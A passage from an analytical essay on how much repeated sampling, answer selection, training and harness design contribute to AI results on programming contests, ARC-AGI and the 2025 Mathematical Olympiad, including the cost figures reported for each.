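| o1-ioi | 10,000 | 50 | at random | 156 |
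| o1-ioi | 10,000 | 50 | clusters and scores | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | 10,000 | no selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 1,024 | 50 | most computation | 395.64 |

The reduction in sampling may be larger than tenfold, because OpenAI gives the 10,000 figure per subtask in some passages and per problem in another. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tokens per program, so the saving in computing is unknown. It also ran o3 on the problems after the contest, although it reports that the model's training data ended before the olympiad and that a search of that data found none of the problems.

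o3 had taken over some of the checking. On problems where a program is hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs and compared the outputs. OpenAI says nobody designed this strategy and calls such techniques a "more than adequate replacement" for the hand-built pipeline. That is fair as far as clustering goes, but o3 still had a thousand attempts and 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI doesn't report what a single attempt would have scored.

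### How o3 got its Codeforces rating

OpenAI published the success rate of single attempts on Codeforces problems. An earlier version of o3 got a Codeforces rating of 2724, in the 99.8th percentile. To calculate the rating, OpenAI simulated o3's entry in 12 contests held between December 2023 and August 2024. It sampled 1,162 attempts at each problem, ranked them with a learned scoring function and submitted up to ten. A problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed the full tests. OpenAI then worked out where o3 would have placed in each contest and found the rating that best fit those places, given the human entrants' ratings.

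Contestants earn fewer points the longer they take, so the calculation also needs a solving time. OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed submissions, rather than a score based on o3's own time. The 2724 rating therefore reflects o3's solutions but a typical human solver's speed.

OpenAI says that o3's real times would have produced a higher rating, assuming enough machines to run every attempt at once. With fewer machines the rating could have been lower, so a rating based on o3's own times would depend partly on how many machines were available, as AlphaCode's did. Using human times avoids this problem but also hides how much computation the search used.

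The ranking of the attempts also matters. OpenAI lists how many of the 1,162 attempts were correct for each of the 102 problems, and adding up those results shows what the search contributed.

| Attempts used on each problem | Problems solved, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| One at random | 46 on average |
| Ten at random | 62 on average |
| The top-ranked of 1,162 | 62 |
| The ten top-ranked of 1,162 | 73 |
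| All 1,162 (coverage) | 79 |

A typical attempt by o3 was correct 45% of the time, and the search raised the share of problems solved to 72%. The scoring function placed a correct program in the top ten for 73 of the 79 problems that had one. For one problem, only six attempts were correct, and the function ranked one of them first.

Both explanations of high scores apply here, to different problems. o3 solved 46 of the 73 problems in more than half of its attempts, and those needed almost no search. On another 11, it succeeded in fewer than 5% of its attempts. These were mostly hard problems, which separate the best contestants from the rest, so o3's rating would probably be much lower without the search.

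In the same paper, the weaker o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 without selection, 2092 when OpenAI discarded programs that failed the public tests, and 2214 with the full selection method. Selection thus added 407 points, while the extra training had added 134 to o1's rating of 1673. o3's rating was 510 points higher than o1-ioi's with full selection.

### Do trained models solve anything new?

Training clearly raised the success rate of single attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether training also raised coverage. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving both versions the same prompts and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most comparisons used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, on six sets of mathematics problems. They also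 tested programming and problems with pictures.

The trained models were well ahead with one attempt per problem, but the untrained "base" models overtook them as the number of attempts grew to tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same on the programming and picture problems.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and followed both measures on 821 test problems.

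| Training steps | One attempt | Coverage with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, one base model found answers to 23. Its trained version found answers to 19, all of which were among those 23. For two of the problems, Yue and colleagues also checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that it was quite likely to do so.

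They concluded that the training makes a model more likely to use solution methods it already had, but causes it to lose some rarer ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from the worked solutions of a stronger one, raised the whole curve, so coverage can grow when a model gets new methods from outside. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which existing successes become more reliable but the model loses access to other correct solutions.

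Zhou's explanation of the losses starts with GRPO's weights. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight contains no correct attempt 92% of the time, so the problem usually contributes nothing to training. Training on other problems also makes the model's attempts less varied, and the rare correct ones can disappear before training reinforces them. Groups of 32 would contain a correct attempt 28% of the time, compared with 8% for groups of eight. Yue and colleagues found slightly better coverage with groups of 32, but the base model's coverage was still higher in the end.

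### Replies and later tests

Some of the base models' successes over many attempts are luck. Wen and colleagues counted a correct answer only if another AI model judged the reasoning behind it to be correct too. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The advantage was much less clear on easier problems, and there was none on a set with many physics questions.

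Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing and read some of the solutions. They found at least one sound solution for five of six of the hardest AIME problems that their base model got right. The sample is small, but guessing can't easily explain the whole effect.

The trained models also do better on the stricter count proposed by Dragoi and colleagues. GRPO training raised the share of unfamiliar problems solved in at least a fifth of attempts from 15% to 23%, and the share solved in at least four-fifths from 1% to 12%.

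In another reply, *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) questioned whether the curves really cross. He counted a crossing only if there was statistical evidence that the trained model was ahead with few attempts and behind with many. He retested four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used, on a pool of 1,000 problems. All four curves crossed, but three of the crossings could have been due to chance, and the fourth passed the test only narrowly. These tests had limited power, though. For one model in the same study, the method would have confirmed a crossing of the size observed only about 14% of the time.

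The token limit alone can change the result, because base models often run out of tokens before they finish, which counts as a failure. For a small model called DeepScaleR, Chen Yang found no crossing with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an unconvincing one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. He then tested four models on 1,060 new problems with the 32,000-token limit. Two with 1.5 billion parameters showed a crossing, scoring 8 and 11 points higher than their base models with one attempt but about 2 points lower with 128. Two with 7 billion parameters showed no convincing loss.

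The losses came from only 2% to 3% of the problems, which the base model had sometimes solved and the trained model never did. On these, the trained model usually repeated one wrong answer. Training could have opposite effects on problems of equal difficulty. The base model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one 105 times and the other never.

Coverage grew in other experiments. Zhang and colleagues found that 256 attempts solved 57% to 59% of their programming problems before the main stage of reinforcement learning and 73% after it. The earlier practice in judging programs had raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26% but left coverage about the same. *AuXSpec* (2026) also reports higher coverage after training, for a model that writes formal descriptions of what programs should do. With 256 attempts, the trained model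 solved 96.3% of the problems and the starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to simplify logic circuits. In 16 attempts, the trained model could find short solutions that its earlier version rarely found in 1,024. They attribute this to the model combining simple steps it could already perform into reliable larger ones.

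One suggested reason the results differ is that many experiments stop too early. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) notes that training often ends after a few hundred steps, before a model has had much chance to explore. But long training isn't enough by itself. ProRL was trained for an unusually long time and was still one of the small models that lost coverage in Chen Yang's test. The task and the starting model probably matter as well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that programming offers more ways to solve a problem and a stricter check, which would give a model more to discover during training.

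*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that every gain at one attempt brings a loss at many. Its model assumes that training shifts weight among a fixed set of solution strategies and can't add new ones, so the cases in which coverage grew are evidence against the claim as a general law. The losses may also be partly avoidable. Zhou changed GRPO to keep the model close to its original behaviour on problems that the base model hadn't solved in eight tries, and got better results than ordinary GRPO both at one attempt and at 256. *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on both measures from penalising wrong attempts more heavily than it rewards right ones.

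Still, when training starts from a model that already reasons at length, newly solved problems seem to account for little of the gain. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with their starting models on mathematics and physics. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score, after subtracting the reverse cases. The rest of the gain came from finishing within the token limit and from being right more often. At tight limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change.

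o3's advantage over o1-ioi is harder to explain by concentration alone. With 50 submissions, o3 scored more than o1-ioi did with 10,000, so it wasn't just finding o1-ioi's best programs sooner. But o3 also had newer data and possibly much longer attempts, so OpenAI's figures don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### What a better first attempt is worth

Even if training only concentrates existing ability, it can make a model far more useful. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in 1,000 attempts to one in two. With 5,000 attempts, both versions are almost certain to produce at least one right answer, so they look equally capable by that measure. But the earlier version produces about five right answers and nearly 5,000 wrong ones, and a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers would leave about 50 of them mixed in with the five. The trained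 version needs two attempts on average, so someone without a good verifier can use it.

By the definition of search amplification used here, that is a real improvement in single attempts rather than search amplification, because the search happened during training and its results are now part of the model. In the 450-step experiment by Yue and colleagues, training raised the score for a single attempt by 18 points but lowered the score for 256 attempts with a perfect verifier by five. Coverage matters more for problems that nobody can yet solve reliably, because rare successes may be the only ones available.

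If the trained model also writes more per attempt, its attempts may be better only because they are longer. Zhang and colleagues accounted for this by plotting coverage against total tokens instead of attempts. The trained model had higher coverage at every token budget, so length doesn't explain the gain in their experiment.

Search still added a lot on top of training. A version of their model solved 34% of the problems in one attempt of about 60,000 tokens, and 61% when it ran 16 lines of work in parallel, each with up to 16 rounds of checking and revision. This took an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem, over 100 times as many as a single attempt. The model judged its own programs, but not especially well. In a test with eight attempts and no revision, at least one program was correct for 54% of the problems, and the model submitted a correct one for 48%.

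## 2024 to 2026: the falling cost of solving ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI results include what they cost to produce, unlike most AI results from programming contests. ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs the test, has required this since December 2024, when a version of o3 scored 87.5% at an estimated $4,560 per puzzle. Fourteen months later, a commercial model scored higher at $1.88 per puzzle.

### A puzzle in miniature

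François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, introduced the puzzles in 2019 to test how well a solver copes with something new. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and a single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Real grids have up to 30 rows and columns and ten colours, but three by three is enough to show the idea. Here R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty cell:

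```
Example 1             Example 2             New grid
. . .      . . .      . B .      . B .      . . .
R . .  ->  R R R      . . .  ->  . B .      . . .  ->  ?
. . .      . . .      . . .      . B .      . . R
```

A red cell fills its row and a blue cell fills its column, so the answer has a red bottom row. But both examples also fit a rule in which a cell at the left edge fills its row and any other cell fills its column, and that rule gives the wrong answer here. Real puzzles usually have about three examples, which rule out many wrong rules like this one but not all, so false accepts are possible here too.

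A solver gets two guesses, and one of them must have every cell of the answer right. ARC Prize publishes some of its puzzles, but most of the scores below come from its "semi-private" sets, which are unpublished puzzles it uses to test commercial models.

### Thousands of programs for one puzzle

In mid-2024 ordinary language models were very bad at this. GPT-4o scored about 5%. Ryan Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, got 50% out of the same model on 100 of the public test puzzles, using an approach close to AlphaCode's:

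1. GPT-4o saw the puzzle as an image and in several text versions, along with handwritten examples of careful reasoning. It then wrote about 5,000 Python programs, each an attempt at the rule.
2. Greenblatt took the 12 most promising programs, showed GPT-4o what they actually produced on the examples, and collected about 3,000 attempts to fix them.
3. The programs that got every example right voted on the new grid, and the three most popular answers became the submission. (With two guesses instead of three, the score was 48%.)

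Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points, so sampling alone gets expensive quickly. Much of the score came from better prompts and the repair step. The first 5,000 or so programs scored 37%, and Greenblatt's earliest prompt would have needed about 43,000 programs to match that. The repair step then raised the score to 50%. Without it, the best prompt would have needed about 100,000 programs to reach the same score. Reaching 70% with the full method would have taken about two million programs.

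The method scored 43% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize reports that it used 2,048 programs per puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* puts the cost at $40,000, or $400 for each of the 100 puzzles.

ARC Prize was unimpressed by the sampling. It pointed out that brute-force search with no AI can solve at least half of the puzzles, and estimated that beating the test by sampling would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. Greenblatt replied to this kind of criticism that choosing the best of 6,000 programs works only if the model's guesses are already close to the right one, and that choosing among random Python programs would fail. Both points seem right, since GPT-4o could partly infer the rules but needed a very large number of samples to produce a correct answer.

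Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur, cut that price in December 2024 with a refinement loop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs, the loop scored them on the puzzle's examples, and the best ones became the starting point for the next round. ARC Prize reports that the method scored 53.6% with at most 500 programs per puzzle, while the model scored 14% on its own. The method cost $29 per puzzle.

### The o3 test

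The same month, OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test an unreleased version of o3, the reasoning model whose later results in programming contests came from 1,000 or so attempts per problem. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes two runs on the semi-private set:

| | Small run | Large run |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
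| Total tokens, 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $27 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize describes the large run as using 172 times the compute. That could mean that o3 thought for longer, or that it made more attempts of the same length, and the token counts settle which:

- Small run: 33.5 million tokens ÷ 100 puzzles ÷ 6 samples = about 56,000 tokens per sample.
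- Large run: 5.7 billion tokens ÷ 100 puzzles ÷ 1,024 samples = about 56,000 tokens per sample.

The samples were equally long, so the extra 12 points came from having more of them. By the same calculation, the small run used about 46,000 tokens per sample on 400 public puzzles and scored 82.8%, while the large run used about 23,000 and scored 91.5%. ARC Prize doesn't explain why the large run's samples were shorter, but longer thinking can't be the reason it scored higher.

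The 12-point gain is therefore a fairly clean example of search amplification. The large run used about 170 times as many samples as the small run and roughly halved the share of puzzles that o3 got wrong, from 24.3% to 12.5%. It took only about ten times as long. The small run also includes some amplification because it used six samples, and ARC Prize gives neither the score for a single sample nor the rule used to choose among them.

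### Three prices for the same tokens

OpenAI never sold the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested, so it never had a price. ARC Prize multiplied the token count by the price of whichever OpenAI model seemed closest, and changed its mind twice:

| Price used | Per million tokens | Small run, per puzzle | Large run, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro (March 2025) | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
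| o3-pro (December 2025) | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The amount of computing is the same in every row. ARC Prize's table still lists $167 per puzzle for the small run on the public puzzles, which is based on the old $600 rate. At the $80 rate, it would be about $22. None of these figures is what OpenAI spent, and any claim about how far the cost of solving ARC-AGI has fallen depends on which figure it starts from.

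### Chollet's reading

Chollet thought the result was a real breakthrough. In the ARC Prize report, he argued that the scores "aren't just the result of applying brute force compute to the benchmark", because GPT-4 could not have reached them with any amount of extra computing power.

Chollet's explanation was that an ordinary language model stores millions of small procedures and fetches the one that a prompt calls for, but a new puzzle needs a new combination of them. He proposed that o3 builds one by searching over chains of thought, each of which is in effect a program written in English, while another model judges which ones look promising. He compared this to the tree search in AlphaZero and said that it was speculation. He also saw a weakness in this method. Greenblatt could run a Python program on the examples to see whether it worked, but nobody can run a program written in English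 that way, so a model has to judge it and may judge badly on unfamiliar problems.

The token counts support the first part of this. Six samples from o3 did far better than 2,048 programs from GPT-4o, even though the GPT-4o programs had an outside check, so the typical attempt must have improved a great deal. The counts give less support to the second part. Chollet attributed the tens of millions of tokens per puzzle to a search through an enormous number of paths, but the large run's 57 million tokens per puzzle were divided among 1,024 samples of ordinary length. Any search within one sample therefore fitted into about 56,000 tokens, and the model could have done that much by trying ideas and backtracking in a single chain of text.

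### The o3 that customers got

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives it 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, o3 answered only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. At high effort, it answered just 37. It got 82% of those right, but they were mostly the easy ones, so ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard.

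OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the December version. The released model had less computing power available per answer, and OpenAI had adapted it for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the December version on 75% of the public training puzzles, but said it had not trained the released one directly on ARC. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the 23-point gap between 53% and 75.7% came from fewer samples.

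### From $4,560 to $1.88

| System | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, with GPT-4o | June 2024 | 43.0% | $400 |
| Berman, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | December 2024 | 53.6% | $29 |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |

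The cost fell by a factor of about 2,400 from the large o3 run to Opus 4.6. Reducing the number of samples from 1,024 to six accounts for a factor of about 170, and the remaining factor of 14 is the difference between o3's small run and Opus 4.6. So most of the fall came from no longer needing the big search, which Opus 4.6 could do without because its attempts were so much better. At Anthropic's list price of $25 per million output tokens, $1.88 buys at most about 75,000 tokens for the whole puzzle. That isn't much more than a single o3 sample, and it is too few for hundreds of hidden attempts of that length.

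ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI in July 2026. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, ten models or model families from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored 98.5%, so this version no longer distinguishes them. Even the cheap DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%.

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize introduced in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles require several steps of reasoning or several rules at once. The released o3 got 2.9% on it, at $2.52 per puzzle. ARC Prize also runs an annual contest for small systems with a strict computing limit. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives that year's winning score as 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle. Berman's newer method, which evolved instructions in English instead of programs, got 29.4% but cost about $30 per puzzle. ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop".

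A year later, scores were much higher. Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November. The top score in the contest also rose to a similar level. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner scored 91.25% in the results of 4 December, with a system that anyone can download and run offline.

### Games without instructions

The third version of ARC-AGI, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells with a few keys and a click. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers tested each game with up to a million random actions to make sure that luck alone wouldn't clear any level after the first.

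The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each level, ARC Prize compares the AI's count with the median among people who completed that level. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so if the median is 20 actions and the AI takes 40, it gets (20/40)², or a quarter of the credit. *Schema* (2026) reports that later levels carry more weight and that there are 25 public games and 55 semi-private ones.

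This makes Greenblatt's kind of search useless, because each wrong guess in the game lowers the score. But reasoning, tool use and retries inside the model do not count as moves, so an AI can think for as long as its owner will pay for, or build a copy of the game and search through that. A high score shows that the system learned from little experience, but not how much computing it used.

Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

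### What the surrounding software adds

To play a game, a model needs a program, usually called a harness, to show it each frame, pass on its moves and control what it remembers. OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly, and found that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it got too long. So the model had to work out the game again at each turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning, and summarising old material instead of deleting it, raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of output tokens to about a sixth.

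Chollet accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use, provided that companies report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes two kinds of result, described in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. One uses a standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other uses a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

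| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The better memory reduced the amount of computing, so this gap isn't a result of search amplification. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens in cases that Astra solved with both harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra cost more at low effort ($38,166, scoring 17.5%) than at maximum effort ($26,098, scoring 62.7%), presumably because a model that plans badly makes more moves and each move adds to the cost.

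Custom harnesses can add far more. Several entries on ARC Prize's community leaderboard report 99% to 100% on the public games, and the cheapest cost $400 for all 25 games. Many entries have the model write its own simulation of the game, check it against the moves so far, and use it to plan. An entry from ARC Prize itself, which it describes as having "maximum human intelligence" built into its harness, got 95.3% in April, when the leading models on their own scored below 1%.

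NVIDIA (2026) says that its AVO system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the 30% is from the semi-private games and the 100% is from the public ones, which seem to be easier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the same harness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, played every game with one Claude model and used a stronger one to replay games that scored below 80. They kept the higher score for each replayed game, which means they selected results using the benchmark's own scores as the verifier.

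### Who the humans were

ARC Prize's human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 is for a group of people, not an individual. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested over 400 people without training and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved within two guesses. The 100% therefore means that somebody could solve each puzzle, and an average person would score lower. On ARC-AGI-1, two testers individually scored 97% and 98%. An older human score of 85%, often used in comparisons, comes from online workers who attempted the easier training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

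The gap is easiest to see on ARC-AGI-3. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed that level. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort with the adapter, was well ahead of a typical player. It needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

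People were much cheaper than o3 in 2024, when ARC Prize paid them about $5 per puzzle. A puzzle from the first version takes a person around 30 seconds, so the rate was generous and presumably paid mostly for people to turn up. Opus 4.6 already cost less than $5 per puzzle. On the games, people were much cheaper than Astra. Testers got $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed, and they tried about nine games, so each game cost less than $18. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each.

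### Did the companies just train on ARC?

The cost may also have fallen because companies trained their models on huge numbers of ARC-like puzzles. A model trained this way will need few attempts because it has met similar rules before, and the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. The Decoder describes laboratories as tuning their systems to ARC's "specific logic".

ARC Prize believes that this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how it could work: a model invents new puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions, trains on the reasoning that succeeded, and repeats the process millions of times. The paper's evidence is one line of Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning, in which the model treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. The line shows that the model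 had learned ARC data well. But the data had been public for years, and the line doesn't show how many points this added to the model's score.

Small specialised systems suggest that training specifically for ARC could reduce the cost a lot. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch on only ARC puzzles, using one graphics card for an hour and a half. It scored about the same on the public set as Greenblatt's method had on the semi-private set for $40,000. The team that won the 2025 contest used a model with 4 billion parameters and a large supply of artificial puzzles. Neither system is useful for other work, so cheap ARC scores don't require general ability.

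Still, training on ARC can't fully explain the gains. OpenAI says the released o3 was not directly trained on the puzzles, yet it scored 53%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. The ARC-AGI-3 results are harder to interpret. Scores with the standard harness rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months, even though the designers required every game to differ from the others and from existing video games. But 25 of the games were public for all of that time, so companies could have trained on similar ones. Training can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's jump from 13.3% to 38.3%, because OpenAI changed only the settings.

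The direct test would be to train the same model with and without ARC-like puzzles and compare the scores. ARC Prize noted in December 2024 that it hadn't been able to test a version of o3 without the ARC training, and the companies haven't published such a comparison since. ARC-like training probably explains a good part of the fall in cost on the first two versions of ARC-AGI, so the cost of solving an ARC puzzle is a poor guide to the cost of solving a problem that nobody has trained a model for.

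## 2025: olympiad gold medals and what it cost to reproduce them

ARC Prize publishes a cost with most of its scores, but the best-known mathematics results of 2025 had no published cost. In July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had scored 35 out of 42 points at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), exactly enough for a gold medal. Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Neither company said how many attempts its model made, how it chose among them or how much computing it used. Outside researchers soon got similar scores from publicly available models and published their methods, which show much more clearly how a model can reach such a score.

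### What the companies disclosed

Every olympiad problem requires a written proof worth up to 7 points, and a correct answer without a proof earns at most 1, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*. Choosing among attempts therefore requires judging whole proofs. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that only 26 of the 630 students scored more than 35.

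Unlike AlphaProof in 2024, both systems read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

Google DeepMind described its system in an announcement. OpenAI's account comes from interviews and from statements by team members Alexander Wei and Noam Brown, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reprints.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours, like the students | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
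| Tools | No tools, internet or document retrieval | Not stated |
| Extra material | None mentioned | A collection of good solutions, and general tips on olympiad problems |
| Parallel work | Yes, with a "multi-agent component" | Yes, exploring and combining several solutions |
| Selection rule | Not stated | Not stated |
| Attempts, tokens, hardware and cost | Not stated | Not stated |
| Graders | Three former medallists hired by OpenAI | IMO coordinators |

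The mention of a multi-agent component comes from Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the three-person team. Brown said in it that OpenAI had scaled up parallel computing for the olympiad, but he wouldn't describe the techniques in detail. Because the work ran in parallel, the 4.5-hour limit is of little use for estimating the total computing. The interviewer described the system as reasoning for about 100 minutes, but in Wei's announcement that figure is roughly how long top human contestants need for a problem. Brown wrote only that the model thinks for hours.

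OpenAI's team said that it used a lot of computing power on Problem 6, and that the model ended with "no answer" instead of a false proof. A system that can decline to answer must have some way of rating its own work, but OpenAI hasn't explained how its system did this.

OpenAI presented the result as progress on "hard-to-verify tasks". In *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, an online discussion of the announcement, one sceptic replied that proofs are easy to verify in principle, because a proof checker can check them once they are translated into a formal language. Another participant answered that a proof in ordinary language is still much harder to check than a number. The second point matters more for these two results, because OpenAI used no tools, so a proof checker can't have picked its submissions, and Google DeepMind describes its approach as based purely on natural language. If either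 system judged its own attempts, it presumably used a language model to do so.

Google DeepMind's announcement leaves unclear whether the model could look up the collected solutions during the contest or only learned from them beforehand. The IMO confirmed that Google's proofs were complete and correct, but it did not examine the system that produced them. OpenAI ran its own test after the contestants had finished, and its graders agreed unanimously on every proof. Both companies published their proofs, so there is little reason to doubt the scores, but the test conditions are known only from the companies' own statements. This uncertainty also affects comparisons with the students. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* calls these comparisons not entirely fair, since models often write many solutions and submit the one they rate highest.

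### Public models on the same problems

Researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT gave the same six problems to models that anyone could use (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025, *MathArena*). A model wrote 32 proofs for a problem, then judged them in pairs in a knockout tournament. The researchers repeated this best-of-32 procedure four times per problem, and two human judges graded each winning proof.

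| Model | Average score, out of 42 | Cost of one run on all six problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 | $54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | $108 |
| o3 | 7.0 | $56 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | $26 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | $132 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.9 | $15 |

A bronze medal took 19 points, so none of the models would have won a medal. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, because it came out after the olympiad and OpenAI could have trained it on the problems.

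Even these scores depended heavily on selection. One judge looked through some of the unselected proofs, found many very weak, and estimated that without the tournament the scores would have been below 10%. GPT-5 got 38% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 32%, so by this rough estimate, choosing among 32 proofs at least tripled their scores.

### How hard the problems were

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals were weak evidence of new ability. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who gives the easiest olympiad problems a 5 and "brutal" ones a 50. The models solved five problems, rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, but not the sixth, rated 50. An olympiad normally has two hard problems, and only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower.

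AI systems had already solved harder problems than these five. In May 2025, Google announced that a version of Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and in 2024 AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40. Problem 6 was much harder than anything an AI system had solved. The 2025 olympiad therefore had no problem at the level of difficulty where a moderate improvement would have shown.

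The proofs fit this interpretation. Problem 3, the hardest of the five, can be solved by substituting prime numbers into a condition and following the consequences, which both models did. In Problem 1, a person can look at a triangle of points, see that one of the lines must run along a side, and remove that side to leave a smaller triangle of the same kind. The models reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra. No language model even found the right final answer to Problem 6.

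Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability. Each model had one submission per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. But a model can make any number of attempts before submitting one proof, so the models may have written correct proofs more often, or they may have become better at recognising them. We can't tell which from the companies' statements.

### A loop that checks and rewrites

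Within days of the announcements, two researchers reported reaching the same score with Gemini 2.5 Pro and no extra training. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used a refinement loop in which one model played every part:

1. The model writes a proof. Its instructions stress rigour and tell it to report partial results honestly if it can't finish.
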